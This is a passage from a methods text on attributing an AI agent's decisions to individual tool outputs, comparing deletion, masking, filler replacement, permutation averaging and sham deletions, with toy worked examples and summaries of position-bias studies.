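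If a model counts spans, masking from the first pass may change the count while keeping the token positions. In the toy prompt with the weather report (N), the policy page (A) and the contrary record (B), masking N leaves A in the weak middle slot if the model works out an output's slot from its token position. Support then stays at 0, and N gets its correct score of 0. If the model instead counts the outputs it can read, A becomes the first of two, support rises to 1, and N scores −1, as it does under deletion.

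| How the model determines slots | N's score, deletion | N's score, masked from the first pass | N's score, masked after processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Count of readable outputs | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Masking after processing gives 0 in both rows because the model computed the states of A and B while N was visible, so A and B keep their original places. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the signal of place in the states of the listed items. But this masking gives the right score here only because N contains nothing relevant. If a span had useful content, the later states would supply much of it, as they did in the historical questions.

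A compromise would be to mask an output's contents from the first pass but leave the markers around the message visible, so the model can still count the message. The agent would then see an empty tool result, which could affect its behaviour in the same way as a placeholder. None of these experiments tested this approach.

### Access and cost

Masking requires control over the attention computation in every layer, which in practice means having the model's weights and running the model on one's own software. Outsiders studying a closed model can therefore delete or replace text but cannot mask it, unless they use an open substitute model to compute the support values.

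Even with access to the weights, some architectures make masking incomplete. Only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B use ordinary attention that a mask can block. The other 48 are recurrent and compress everything read so far into a running state. Zhou and colleagues masked the outdated records in a long list of numbered facts after Qwen3.8-27B had processed it. The model still quoted a masked record, with its number and old content, in 148 of 373 answers, compared with 297 when nothing was masked. Recurrent layers can't be the whole explanation, because a Gemma 4 model without them also quoted masked records in 96 answers. For a model like Qwen3.8, masking from the first pass would also have to make the recurrent layers skip the span.

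Masking a span after the model has processed it takes little compute because the investigator can reuse the entire cache. Masking from the first pass takes about as much compute as deletion, since the model must recompute everything after the span. By KVEraser's formula, the attention compute for a recomputed suffix grows with the suffix's length times the combined length of prefix and suffix. Scoring an early tool output in a long trajectory therefore takes the most compute.

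KVEraser avoids most of this computation by replacing the erased span's states with learned ones that counteract the span's traces in the suffix. On the tool-selection test, the model chose the right tool in 86 of 100 cases without the suffix being recomputed. But Li and colleagues trained KVEraser to reproduce the model's output for p + s, the prompt with the span cut out and the gap closed. To the extent that it succeeds, an ablation score computed with it would contain the same positional confound as one computed by ordinary deletion, even though the remaining tokens keep their positions.

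## Averaging over arrangements and scoring position separately

Placeholders, filler and masks are meant to keep a prompt's arrangement fixed while removing one span's influence. An investigator can instead put the spans in many different orders, compute the ablation score for each order and average the results. The investigator can also score position separately.

### Permutation averaging

In their study of position bias, Li and colleagues describe a reordered prompt as a fixed query joined to the same segments in an order π. With C_π for the prompt in that order, and m orders drawn at random, the averaged leave-one-out score of span sᵢ is

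mean score of sᵢ = (1/m) × Σ [ support(C_π) − support(C_π without sᵢ) ]

Both prompts in each difference use the same order. The investigator reports the mean and spread of the individual scores, using a measure of spread such as the range or standard deviation.

In the toy prompt with the weather report (N), the policy page (A) and the contrary record (B), only the middle slot of the full prompt has a reduced weight. The six orders therefore give three distinct results, each occurring twice:

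| Output in the middle | Support, full prompt | N's score | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| A (the agent's order) | 0 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| B | 1.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 5/6 | −1/6 | +11/6 | −7/6 |

Averaging shrinks N's error from −1 to −1/6 but doesn't remove it. Each output is now in the weak slot in an equal share of the orders, but that slot exists only when there are three outputs. An output's average weight is 5/6 in the full prompt and 1 after any deletion, so deleting N still strengthens A and B. Averaging over more orders can't fix this, because the deletion leaves one fewer output in every order.

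The same applies to Shapley values. If a coalition's value is its average support over all orders of its members, N contributes −1/6 when it joins last and nothing otherwise. Its Shapley value is therefore −1/18, compared with −1/3 when the outputs were in their original order.

Game theorists have studied games in which a coalition's value depends on the order of its members. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) calls these generalised cooperative games. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains an extension of the Shapley value to such games by Nowak and Radzik. This extension always places the newcomer last, so joining order and text order are the same. In the toy prompt, it gives −1/12 for N, +25/12 for A and −7/6 for B. In a real prompt, it would measure every span right before the decision, as prefix gain does.

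Replacing an output with a placeholder of strength 0 keeps the number of slots constant. Combined with averaging, it gives N its correct score:

| Score | N | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, agent's order | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Deletion, averaged over orders | −1/6 | +11/6 | −7/6 |
| Shapley value, averaged over prompt orders | −1/18 | +35/18 | −19/18 |
| Replacement, agent's order | 0 | +1 | −1 |
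| Replacement, averaged over orders | 0 | +5/3 | −5/6 |

The policy page contributed +1 in the prompt the agent read, where it was in the weak slot. It scores +2 in four of the six orders and +1 in the other two, so its average is +5/3. An investigator needs the +1 to explain this refund, but the average is more useful for judging how much the page would usually matter.

### Cost and balanced designs

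Eight spans can be arranged in 40,320 orders. Leave-one-out scoring takes nine prompts for a single order, but scoring every order takes 40,320 full prompts and another 40,320 with one span removed, so investigators have to sample orders.

The standard error of a mean over m random orders is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of m. N's deletion scores in the toy prompt have a standard deviation of 0.62. The standard error is therefore 0.31 with four random orders, almost twice the mean being estimated, and 0.06 with 100 orders.

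A Latin square puts each of n spans in every slot exactly once, using only n orders. The simplest one rotates the list: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses random Latin squares to test models that choose from a list of options. In the toy prompt, the three rotations put each output in the middle once, so they give the exact mean with three orders instead of six. This works because the toy prompt has only slot effects, which are additive.

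Rotation keeps most neighbouring spans together. In the four rotations above, B comes directly after A three times and never directly after C or D. If a span's effect depends on what precedes it, the square ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB is better because every span directly follows every other span exactly once. Such squares exist for any even number of spans.

Deleting a span unbalances any Latin square of n spans when n is more than two, because the remaining spans can't each appear equally often in n − 1 slots across n prompts. For example, deleting D from the four rotations of ABCD leaves ABC, BCA, CAB and ABC, so A comes first in half of them. Replacing a span keeps all n slots, so the square stays balanced. Fully random orders also stay balanced on average, since deleting a span from a random order leaves a random order of the rest.

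### What averaging leaves in real models

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example of how rotation cancels a preference for one slot. They asked a small model, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which items would be most useful during a power failure. It chose the first option in all four rotations. Averaging over the rotations gave the correct answer (flashlights and batteries) a probability of 0.38 and the runner-up 0.24.

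Across 1,200 questions, averaging four rotations raised the accuracy of the unrounded Qwen3-0.6B by 5.3 percentage points and that of Qwen3-1.7B by 3.8. Khan and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the rotations of the reversed list. If rotation removed all order effects, the two averages would always give the same answer. Their answers differed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, down from 42% and 28% with single orders. The remaining disagreement must come from something rotation preserves, such as which option follows which.

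Liu and colleagues found a similar limit. They measured the gap between a model's average accuracy and the share of questions it answered correctly in every order they tried. On a hard set of questions with about ten options each, the gap was 8.7 points after averaging over all the rotations and 7.8 after averaging over only eight random orders. They suggest that rotations preserve some bias because the options stay in the same relative order. Over seven datasets, the gap fell from 10.4 points to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 with two, four and eight random orders, so each doubling of the number of orders reduced the gap by less than the one before.

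An investigator could use less compute by estimating each slot's bias once and correcting for it everywhere. In the same comparison, one such correction widened the average gap from 10.4 to 12.5 points, and another left it unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the order sensitivity is specific to each question. An investigator therefore can't expect a fixed adjustment for each slot to remove positional bias from ablation scores.

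When a model's output is a ranking, there are no probabilities to average. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced *permutation self-consistency*, which has the model rank the input list in 20 shuffled orders, then picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the 20 outputs. On sorting arithmetic expressions, this raised GPT-4's Kendall's τ with the correct order from 0.835 to 0.896, and Mistral-7B's from 0.347 to 0.529. Five shuffles gave about two-thirds of the gain from 20. In ranking passages by relevance, 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset improved, but RankVicuna, already fairly robust to order, lost about half a point in two of the other three. An investigator could combine rankings of spans from several orders in this way, but would lose the sizes of the scores.

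### Separate scores for presence and place

Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, score position separately instead of averaging over it. They treat a sequence of n tokens as a game with 2n players, in which each token has one player for its presence and another for its position. The standard Shapley formula then applies to all 2n players.

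If a token's presence player is missing from a coalition S, the method puts a substitute in the token's slot. If place players are missing, it shuffles the corresponding tokens among the slots they originally held. The coalition's value v(S) is the average output over these substitutions and shuffles. If only a and b have fixed places in the sequence abcd, the possible orders are abcd and abdc. A second version fixes only relative order, so a and b can also move together, as in cabd or cdab. Comparing the two versions shows whether a model depends on absolute positions.

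Lu and Datta first tested the method on models whose correct explanations they knew. They trained one model to detect a repeated symbol at the start of an eight-symbol sequence, another to detect adjacent repeats anywhere, and a third to detect any repeat. On sequences that began with a repeat, ordinary Shapley values were identical for all three models and gave all the credit to the first two symbols. The order-sensitive values also gave credit to the positions of those symbols in the first two models, but not in the third. Across these tests with one type of network, the order-sensitive values had a correlation of 0.97 with the correct explanation when absolute positions counted, compared with 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values.

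The next test used pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. "The doctors visited the lawyers" does not imply that the lawyers visited the doctors, but the language model BERT often predicted that it did. Its presence scores totalled 1.01 in favour of the implication, and its place scores totalled −0.60. Additional training on inverted sentences raised accuracy from 58% to 67%. It lowered the presence total to 0.36 but left the place total at −0.58, so the model gave less weight to shared words but no more weight to their order. When the two sentences were identical, the retrained model predicted the implication only 64% of the time, while the original always did.

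Another result is relevant to deletion because it shows the effect of shifting word positions. Judging by the scores, models found the subject partly by its absolute position in sentences such as "the surgeons that owe the chef are short". Adding a single symbol at the start, which shifts every word by one position, lowered four models' accuracy in choosing the verb by 4 to 14 points. For a sentence type without this dependence, accuracy fell by at most 5 points. These older models learn a separate vector for each absolute position, so a small shift may matter less in models with rotary encoding.

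In the toy prompt, the absolute-place version gives these values, with an absent output leaving its slot empty:

| Output | Presence | Place |
|---|---|---|
| N, weather report | 0 | −0.05 |
| A, policy page | +1.25 | −0.17 |
| B, contrary record | −0.94 | −0.09 |

The six values add up to 0, which is the support in the full prompt. The weather report's content correctly gets no credit. The policy page has the most negative place score because fixing its place keeps it in the weak slot. Even N's place counts slightly against the refund, since fixing N in the first slot stops A from moving there.

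Applying this method to real documents would require filler for the absent ones, and filler can have side effects. Documents also differ in length, and swapping a 100-token document with a 500-token one shifts everything between them by 400 tokens. A place score would therefore mix the effects of slot and token position unless the documents were padded to equal length. The number of slots never changes, so the method doesn't measure the effect of having fewer spans. Eight documents make 16 players and 65,536 coalitions, and a coalition with no places fixed would need an average over up to 40,320 orders. An investigator would have to sample both the coalitions and the orders.

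### Models that ignore order

Some designs change the model's internals so that the order of documents or options doesn't affect the output. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a training-free method called PINE. It lets documents attend to one another in both directions and keeps the usual causal mask within each document. For each document, it ranks the others by importance, using attention computed without position encoding, and assigns the most important ones the nearest positions. Neither step uses the input order, so by induction over the layers the output can't depend on it.

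*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) instead numbers the tokens of every option from the same starting position and stops the options from attending to one another. Tree attention, one of the methods Liu and colleagues compared, works in much the same way. Liu and colleagues also tested separate encoding, which processes each option without the question, and a filtered average, which scores options individually and then averages over rotations of a shortlist.

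| Design and test | Ordinary accuracy | Order-invariant accuracy | Cost of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINE, Llama-3-70B judging reasoning | 78.9% | 87.6% | About twice the time |
| Set-LLM, Gemma 2B on science questions | 55.2% | 57.8% | One run, at higher numerical precision |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 67.9% | One run |
| Tree attention, added after training | 67.9% | 66.8% | One run |
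| Separate encoding | 67.9% | 60.5% | Same tokens, but slower |
| Filtered average | 67.9% | 68.5% | 14 to 32 times the tokens |

The last four rows are averages over seven datasets. The Set-LLM row understates the benefit, because the ordinary Gemma model answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly under every order. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned a model for each dataset and tested only multiple-choice questions. They also needed 32-bit arithmetic, since adding the same numbers in a different order produces small rounding differences that build up across layers.

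PINE did less well on questions with retrieved documents. It scored 1.2 points above the ordinary model's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20, where it also took about eight times as long. For recommendations, *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) reports that its single-pass design keeps ranking quality competitive while making rankings almost independent of order.

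Preventing spans from attending to one another can hurt performance when the model has to compare them. With Llama-3-8B on the judging task, an earlier method of this kind scored 56.5% without retraining, compared with 65.3% for the ordinary model and 73.4% for PINE. Tree attention lost only 1.1 points without retraining, but it was tested on scoring short options. Agents often have to read tool outputs together, which is more like the judging task.

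An order-invariant model would simplify ablation. Under tree attention, deleting one branch leaves the internal states of the others unchanged, so the deletion can affect the output only by changing what the final tokens attend to. But the resulting scores explain an agent's action only if the agent itself ran on the order-invariant model.

### Orders an agent could have met

Wang and colleagues design PINE for "position-agnostic documents", whose order shouldn't affect the answer. Much of an agent's trajectory doesn't fit that description. Four tool calls and their outputs make eight messages with 40,320 possible orders, but only 24 remain if each output must directly follow its call. A call that cancels a reservation also can't come before the lookup that found the reservation number. If every step uses the result of the previous one, only one order is valid, so we can't average over different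 orders.

At the other extreme, the only constraint may be that the user's request comes first. *Beyond Shapley* (2026), which studies how to compute Shapley values under causal constraints, gives (n − 1)! valid orders for a graph of this kind, or 5,040 for eight spans.

The order of entries in a log can also carry information. Suppose an agent checks a flight and finds three seats left, then checks again and finds none. Swapping the two outputs should change the agent's decision. An average over both orders would give half its weight to a history in which the seats became available again. An order-invariant model couldn't tell the two histories apart unless the outputs had timestamps. Reordering can also make other text false, such as the statement in the prompt used by Randl and colleagues that the documents were ranked by relevance.

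Asymmetric Shapley values may seem to solve this problem. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, average only over orders that respect known causes:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(i and all players before it in π) − v(all players before i in π) ]

The weights w(π) add up to 1 and are zero for orders that put an effect before its cause. This weighting gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps the efficiency and null-player axioms. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) lists these two axioms among the properties of averages over orders that satisfy a set of precedence rules.

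For three variables where G must precede D, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) lists the allowed orders as GDC, GCD and CGD, each with weight 1/3. If G is a tool call and D is its output, no coalition contains the output without the call. But these are again the orders in which items join a coalition, so the method prevents impossible coalitions without balancing each item's position in the context. If only chronological order is allowed, the result is prefix gain, which has the positional effects described earlier.

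*cc-Shapley* (2026) criticises these values for treating an intermediate variable differently depending on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the reverse. The criticism matters less for trajectories, because the steps always come before the action.

Averaging over prompt orders remains possible wherever a trajectory leaves the order open. An agent that sends three searches at once gets back three outputs that could have arrived in any order. Suppose that in the toy prompt N and A came from parallel calls, while B depended on both. The valid orders are then N, A, B and A, N, B:

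| Order | N's score | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, A, B | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| A, N, B | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

N's mean is further from its correct value of 0 than it was with all six orders. The spread is more useful here, because N's score changes from −1 to 0 when two interchangeable outputs trade places. Reporting "−0.5, ranging from −1 to 0 over two valid orders" would warn readers not to treat the weather report as a reason against the refund.

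The mean alone can be misleading even when all orders are valid. When Vashagh tested all six orders, Claude's choice was nearly fixed for each order, but an average over them would make it look undecided. Reporting how many orders change a score's sign would reveal this dependence on order, as would reporting how well the rankings agree, which Karypis and colleagues measured with Kendall's τ.

Reordering a frozen log also misses order effects from earlier steps, which can build up over a run. On web tasks, Liu and colleagues reordered the options a model chose from at each step. In the worst order, the most robust of ten models kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step, but only 53.8% over the first five steps.

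A score with a small spread can still include positional effects, because an effect common to all valid orders doesn't add to the spread. If the toy's contrary record (B) had to stay in the middle, N's deletion score would be +0.5 in both remaining orders. The spread would be zero, but the whole score would still come from the rearrangement.

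## An experiment that separates lost information from rearrangement

Deletion and replacement can give different scores for the same tool output, even when both are done perfectly, because they measure different effects. An investigator therefore has to decide which effect to measure before choosing a control.

### Two effects of one output

The argument for deletion is that an agent that had never received the output would have had a shorter prompt, with later text at earlier positions, so the shift is part of the output's effect. The argument against deletion is that an explanation should credit an output for its information, not for moving other text.

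Each argument is correct about a different quantity. Deletion measures the effect of the output's presence, including its length and the place it takes up. Keeping the slot measures the effect of the output's content. In the toy prompt, the weather report (N) has an effect through its presence but not through its content, and a single score can't represent both facts.

For agents, the argument from realism is weaker than it looks, because a frozen log with one output cut out doesn't match either way the agent could have missed that output. The agent either didn't make the call or got a different answer. If it didn't make the call, the call itself and any later steps that relied on the answer would be missing too, so the investigator should re-run the agent. If it got a different answer, the prompt might be about as long as before. For example, a weather tool asked about another city still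 returns a weather report, and an email without a hidden instruction still contains the rest of its text.

Scoring only a passage's information also has a problem, because a passage can affect the agent by displacing other text. Suppose a long log pushes a policy page into a part of the prompt that the model uses poorly, and the agent refuses a refund as a result. The log's content didn't cause the refusal, so its content score is 0, and a developer who sees only that score won't find the fault.

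Which quantity to use depends on the purpose:

- **Pruning context.** Someone who wants to shorten a trajectory will send the shortened prompt, so the deletion score is the relevant one, positional effects included. If the software leaves a marker in place of old outputs, the test should leave the same marker.
- **Auditing a decision.** The question is usually whether some piece of information led to the action, such as the instruction in the leaked-address email. That calls for a slot-kept score, with the positional effect reported separately as a sign that the decision was fragile.
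- **Paying sources.** A publisher's payment shouldn't rise because its page happened to push a rival's page into a better slot, so this also calls for a slot-kept score.

Payment raises a further difficulty, because a search engine with room for eight documents would probably fill an empty slot with the ninth. Martinez therefore asks authors to state whether they remove, neutralise or fill a freed slot, how much context they allow, and how they treat copies of the same source. Martinez also distinguishes between removing a source from a fixed list and changing what a publisher offers to the whole engine. Editing a saved prompt cannot estimate the effect of the second change, because the engine searches and ranks again and competitors may change their pages too.

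### Splitting the leave-one-out score

Call the prompt "slot-kept" if a replacement of the same length stands where the output stood. Then

leave-one-out score = [support(full) − support(slot-kept)] + [support(slot-kept) − support(deleted)]

The first difference is the information part and the second is the positional part. This is the earlier definition of the positional confound with a prompt that someone can actually build in place of the imaginary emptied one. With a replacement of strength 0, the toy prompt gives:

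| Output | Full | Slot-kept | Deleted | Leave-one-out score | Information part | Positional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, weather report | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| A, policy page | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| B, contrary record | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Support for the slot-kept prompt cancels when the two parts of a score are added, so an investigator can't detect a bad replacement from the total. With the discouraging marker from the earlier example, N's score of −1 splits into +0.5 and −1.5, and B's score of −2 splits into −0.5 and −1.5. A split is therefore hard to interpret unless the investigator names the replacement.

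The positional part is also the leave-one-out score of the replacement text, which is the effect of deleting irrelevant text of the same length from the same place. This is a sham deletion on a prompt that has already lost the information. In the earlier logit example, a rearrangement changed the log probability far more once the main evidence was gone. The effect of a sham deletion on the intact prompt can therefore be much smaller than the positional part without contradicting it.

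### Seven versions of one trajectory

To score the 500-token output in the trajectory with outputs of 200, 500, 300 and 100 tokens, an investigator can use seven prompts, each followed by the same recorded action. Together, these prompts cover the controls discussed so far.

| Version | Edit | Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | None | | |
| Deleted | Cut the output and close the gap | Intact | Total effect of cutting the output from the log |
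| Neutral filler | Put 500 tokens of unrelated prose in the same tool message | Intact | Lost information, plus any effect of the prose |
| | | Deleted | Positional part for this filler |
| Same-tool filler | Put in a 500-token output from the same tool about another matter | Neutral filler | How much the split depends on the filler |
| Masked | Keep the output but hide it from the first pass onward | Intact | Lost information without any new text |
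| Sham deletion | Cut about 500 tokens of irrelevant text nearby | Intact | Effect of deleting as such, with the evidence present |
| Reordered only | Swap outputs whose order was open | Intact | Effect of order, with all the information present |

The two fillers should be different kinds of text. Unrelated prose looks out of place in a tool message. Another output from the same tool looks natural, but its familiar format may make it compete for the model's attention. If both fillers and the mask give similar estimates of the information part, the result probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one of them. If the estimates differ, the investigator can report only a range.

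When a trajectory contains no irrelevant 500-token stretch to cut, the investigator can instead insert a neutral block beside the output and compare the prompt with and without the block. If the log allows reordering, this comparison is worth repeating on the slot-kept prompt.

An eighth version can show which part of the rearrangement matters. The investigator deletes the second output and adds 500 tokens of neutral prose right after the system prompt. This returns the third output, the fourth output and the decision to their original positions. Only the first output is in a new position, 400 tokens from the decision instead of 900. If support returns to its slot-kept level, the first output's distance from the decision probably mattered little.

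### Choosing and testing the filler

Liu and Liu (2026) provide a good model for using filler in *Reading Is Not Using*, which tested whether a risk disclosure affects a language model's investment advice. For each of twelve companies, they wrote a paragraph disclosing a risk, such as a debt limit with little headroom, and placed it in a condensed annual report. They measured the disclosure's effect as the probability that the model would recommend selling, minus the average probability when each of five neutral paragraphs of equal length replaced it. They used five because any single paragraph shifts the output in its own way.

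Liu and Liu also inserted ten more irrelevant paragraphs in each condition to measure how much such a paragraph can move the result. In a report of 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised a 9-billion-parameter model's sell probability by 3.2 percentage points, clearly more than the irrelevant insertions did. At 128,000 tokens, the increase was 0.4 points. The confidence interval for that effect just excluded zero, so an investigator who compared it only with zero would have counted it as real, but irrelevant paragraphs produced effects of similar size.

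They extended the reports with unrelated accounting and legal prose. When they ran that prose alone, it made the models slightly more optimistic. The same prose surrounded both the disclosure and its neutral replacements, so this shift cancelled in the difference between them. A shift caused by filler in the scored slot does not cancel, because that filler appears on only one side of the comparison.

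The same study varied distance and total length separately. With the total fixed at 8,000 tokens, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the decision changed its effect by less than 0.01 points (confidence interval −0.7 to +0.9). That interval is wide compared with the whole effect at this length, which was only about half a point, so distance could still matter. With the distance fixed at 1,000 tokens, increasing the total from 8,000 to 32,000 lowered the effect by 0.8 points (interval 0.2 to 1.5). For this model, the evidence for an effect of length is stronger than the evidence for an effect of distance. Some of the model's layers are recurrent, so an ordinary transformer might behave differently.

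Liu and Liu then tested disclosures that companies had written themselves. In twenty real filings, they replaced one disclosure with a neutral paragraph of nearly the same length and, in both versions, deleted every other passage that repeated its distinctive amounts. Someone studying an agent's log also has to decide whether to remove copies. In the ZIP code example, replacing only the tool output at step 12 tests that output, while also removing the code from later steps tests the information wherever it appears. For the second comparison, the code must be removed from the later steps in both prompts.

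For a 27-billion-parameter model, replacing the real disclosure changed the sell probability by 3.7 points in a short excerpt, with an interval that narrowly included zero, and by 0.0 points in the full filing. A placebo edit, which replaced an unrelated passage with the same neutral text, changed it by 0.1 points. In experiments that replace text instead of cutting it, this placebo serves the same purpose as a sham deletion.

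### Sham deletions

A sham deletion sometimes gives a clear answer, as it did in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026). The experiment used 64 questions that a model had earlier answered correctly with a certain passage and incorrectly without it. With the prompt intact, most of the model's repeated answers were correct for 63 of the 64 questions. Deleting the passage reduced that number to 9. Deleting a different passage of similar length, which didn't contain the answer, left 57 of 59 questions correct. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the missing information. The size of the gap isn't typical, because the questions were chosen for their dependence on the passage. Counting correct answers can also miss smaller changes in support.

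The result was much less clear in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026), which studied two models that predict whether a machine-learning conference will accept a paper. One edit deleted the paragraphs that reported an experimental result. The sham edit deleted background paragraphs whose total length was within 20% of the result paragraphs' length. The table gives the average change in score at full numerical precision, in standard deviations of the models' scores for unedited papers.

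| Model | Result deleted (102 papers) | Sham (184 papers) | Difference on the 93 papers with both | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on conference submissions | −0.046 | −0.040 | −0.014 | −0.051 to 0.023 |
| Trained on preprints | −0.053 | −0.023 | −0.019 | −0.047 to 0.010 |

Judging by the sham deletion, most of the −0.046 drop from deleting the experimental result could come from deleting any text of that length, so the full drop may not measure the result's value. But the experiment doesn't show that the models ignore results. The intervals are wide enough to include a content effect as large as the effect of an ordinary paragraph rewrite. Background paragraphs may also matter to a paper's chances, in which case the sham removed useful information. In a blind check of 20 result deletions, one author judged six invalid because they left a dangling connective, an empty heading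 or a count of experiments that was no longer correct.

The same mistakes are easy to make with agents' logs. A sham ablation that removes a tool's output but leaves the tool call would measure the effect of breaking the exchange, and a message that looks irrelevant may contain a date or identifier that the action needs.

A sham deletion shows whether deletion as such affects this decision, but even a well-chosen sham's score can't simply be subtracted from every other score. In the toy prompt, N is irrelevant, so deleting it serves as a sham for the other two outputs, with a score of −1. Subtracting that from B's score of −2 gives −1, which is B's information part. Subtracting it from A's score of +1 gives +2, although A's information part is +1. The subtraction fails for A because deleting N moves A out of the weak middle slot, which deleting A can't do. Separating lost information from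 rearrangement for each output therefore requires a replacement in that output's own slot.

### Changing one property in place

The account-number test by Ahad and colleagues moved a value from the user's request to a tool result, which changed both its source and its distance from the decision. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, avoided this ambiguity by changing only the text's label. They built 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next tool call, and added to each prompt one statement labelled either as a trusted current record or as an untrusted external note. They kept the statement's wording and position, the task, and the policy on which sources the agent may rely on the same.

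Across five open models, the two labels led to different choices of tool or argument in 5.4% of comparisons when the statement competed with the correct choice, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. The gap between those rates ranged from 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points across models. Four of the models also provided a measure of support for the correct choice, calculated as a sum of token log-odds. This support fell by 2.08 when the competing statement had the trusted label and by 1.10 when it had the untrusted one. Movement of the text can't explain that difference. But the label is only a line of text, so the test doesn't show whether models keep track of which message or tool a fact came from.

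An investigator can make the same kind of edit to an agent's log by replacing an account number with another of the same token length. This tests one value instead of a whole output, much as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. It is the least disruptive edit available and the best choice when the investigator already suspects a particular fact.

Edits to the full prompt can still miss a dependence that other evidence masks. In one of the tasks, the user authorised two bags, but an outdated preference was for four. A small Qwen model answered two. When Liao and colleagues deleted the authorisation, it answered four, and when they also deleted the preference, it answered two again. The outdated preference did not lead to a wrong answer while the authorisation was present, so an audit of a decision's robustness should also test prompts with some of the valid evidence missing.

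Liao and colleagues also compared deletion with placeholders directly on 90 targets, each of which is one tool choice or one argument. For each target, they calculated what share of the strongest effects, including joint effects of several pieces of context, involved unauthorised evidence. The average was 35.8% with deletion and 35.3% with placeholders, but the two values for a single target differed by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and the two methods' rankings of the targets had a correlation of 0.757. Shuffling the context also changed the averages little, by at most about one percentage point, but the paper does not compare individual targets for that test.

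### Runs, rounding and what to report

With a model that exposes its probabilities, each version takes one run, so scoring one output takes seven. For n outputs, k texts of each kind of filler and m reorderings, the number is

1 + n(2k + 3) + m

With five texts of each kind and one reordering, the experiment takes 54 runs for four outputs and 262 for twenty. A smaller first pass uses the intact prompt plus one deletion and one filler per output, which takes 2n + 1 runs for n outputs. It shouldn't rely on deletion alone, because an information part of +1 and a positional part of −1 add up to a deletion score of 0.

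Studying a model takes far more runs when the investigator cannot see its probabilities. The investigator has to sample actions and count them, and cannot use masking. Sampling each of the other six versions 100 times takes 600 runs. Even then, if the agent takes the action about half the time, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions extends about 14 percentage points in either direction.

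Rounding can also create differences that look like effects. Many models calculate with 16-bit numbers to save memory. Liu and Liu found that this made their model's final scores move in steps of about 0.125, larger than several of the effects they wanted to measure, so they recalculated those scores with 32-bit numbers. Yang and Wang scored the same paragraph rewrites on two types of graphics card. At 16 bits, the score changes on the two cards had correlations of only 0.68 and 0.66 for the two models, compared with above 0.999 at 32 bits. Repeating a run on the same card gave identical results at 16 bits, so repetition alone wouldn't have exposed the problem. Even at 32 bits, adding a single space moved the scores about half as much as an ordinary rewrite, so a few harmless edits of this kind would be a useful addition to the design.

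Martinez's rule about closing gaps or keeping slots is the minimum for a written report. A reader who wants to check the split also needs:

- support for every version, and not just the differences;
- the filler texts, their token counts and the information part under each one;
- the sham's length and location, and the reason for treating it as irrelevant;
- the stage at which any mask took effect, and the treatment of copies;
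- the orders tested, the model that supplied the probabilities and its numerical precision.

The entry for the weather report could read: "The deletion score is −1. The information part is 0 with neutral filler and +0.5 with a marker. The positional part is −1 with neutral filler and −1.5 with a marker." The report's content appears to have no effect under one replacement and some effect under the other, so the entry supports a claim about displacement but not about the content.
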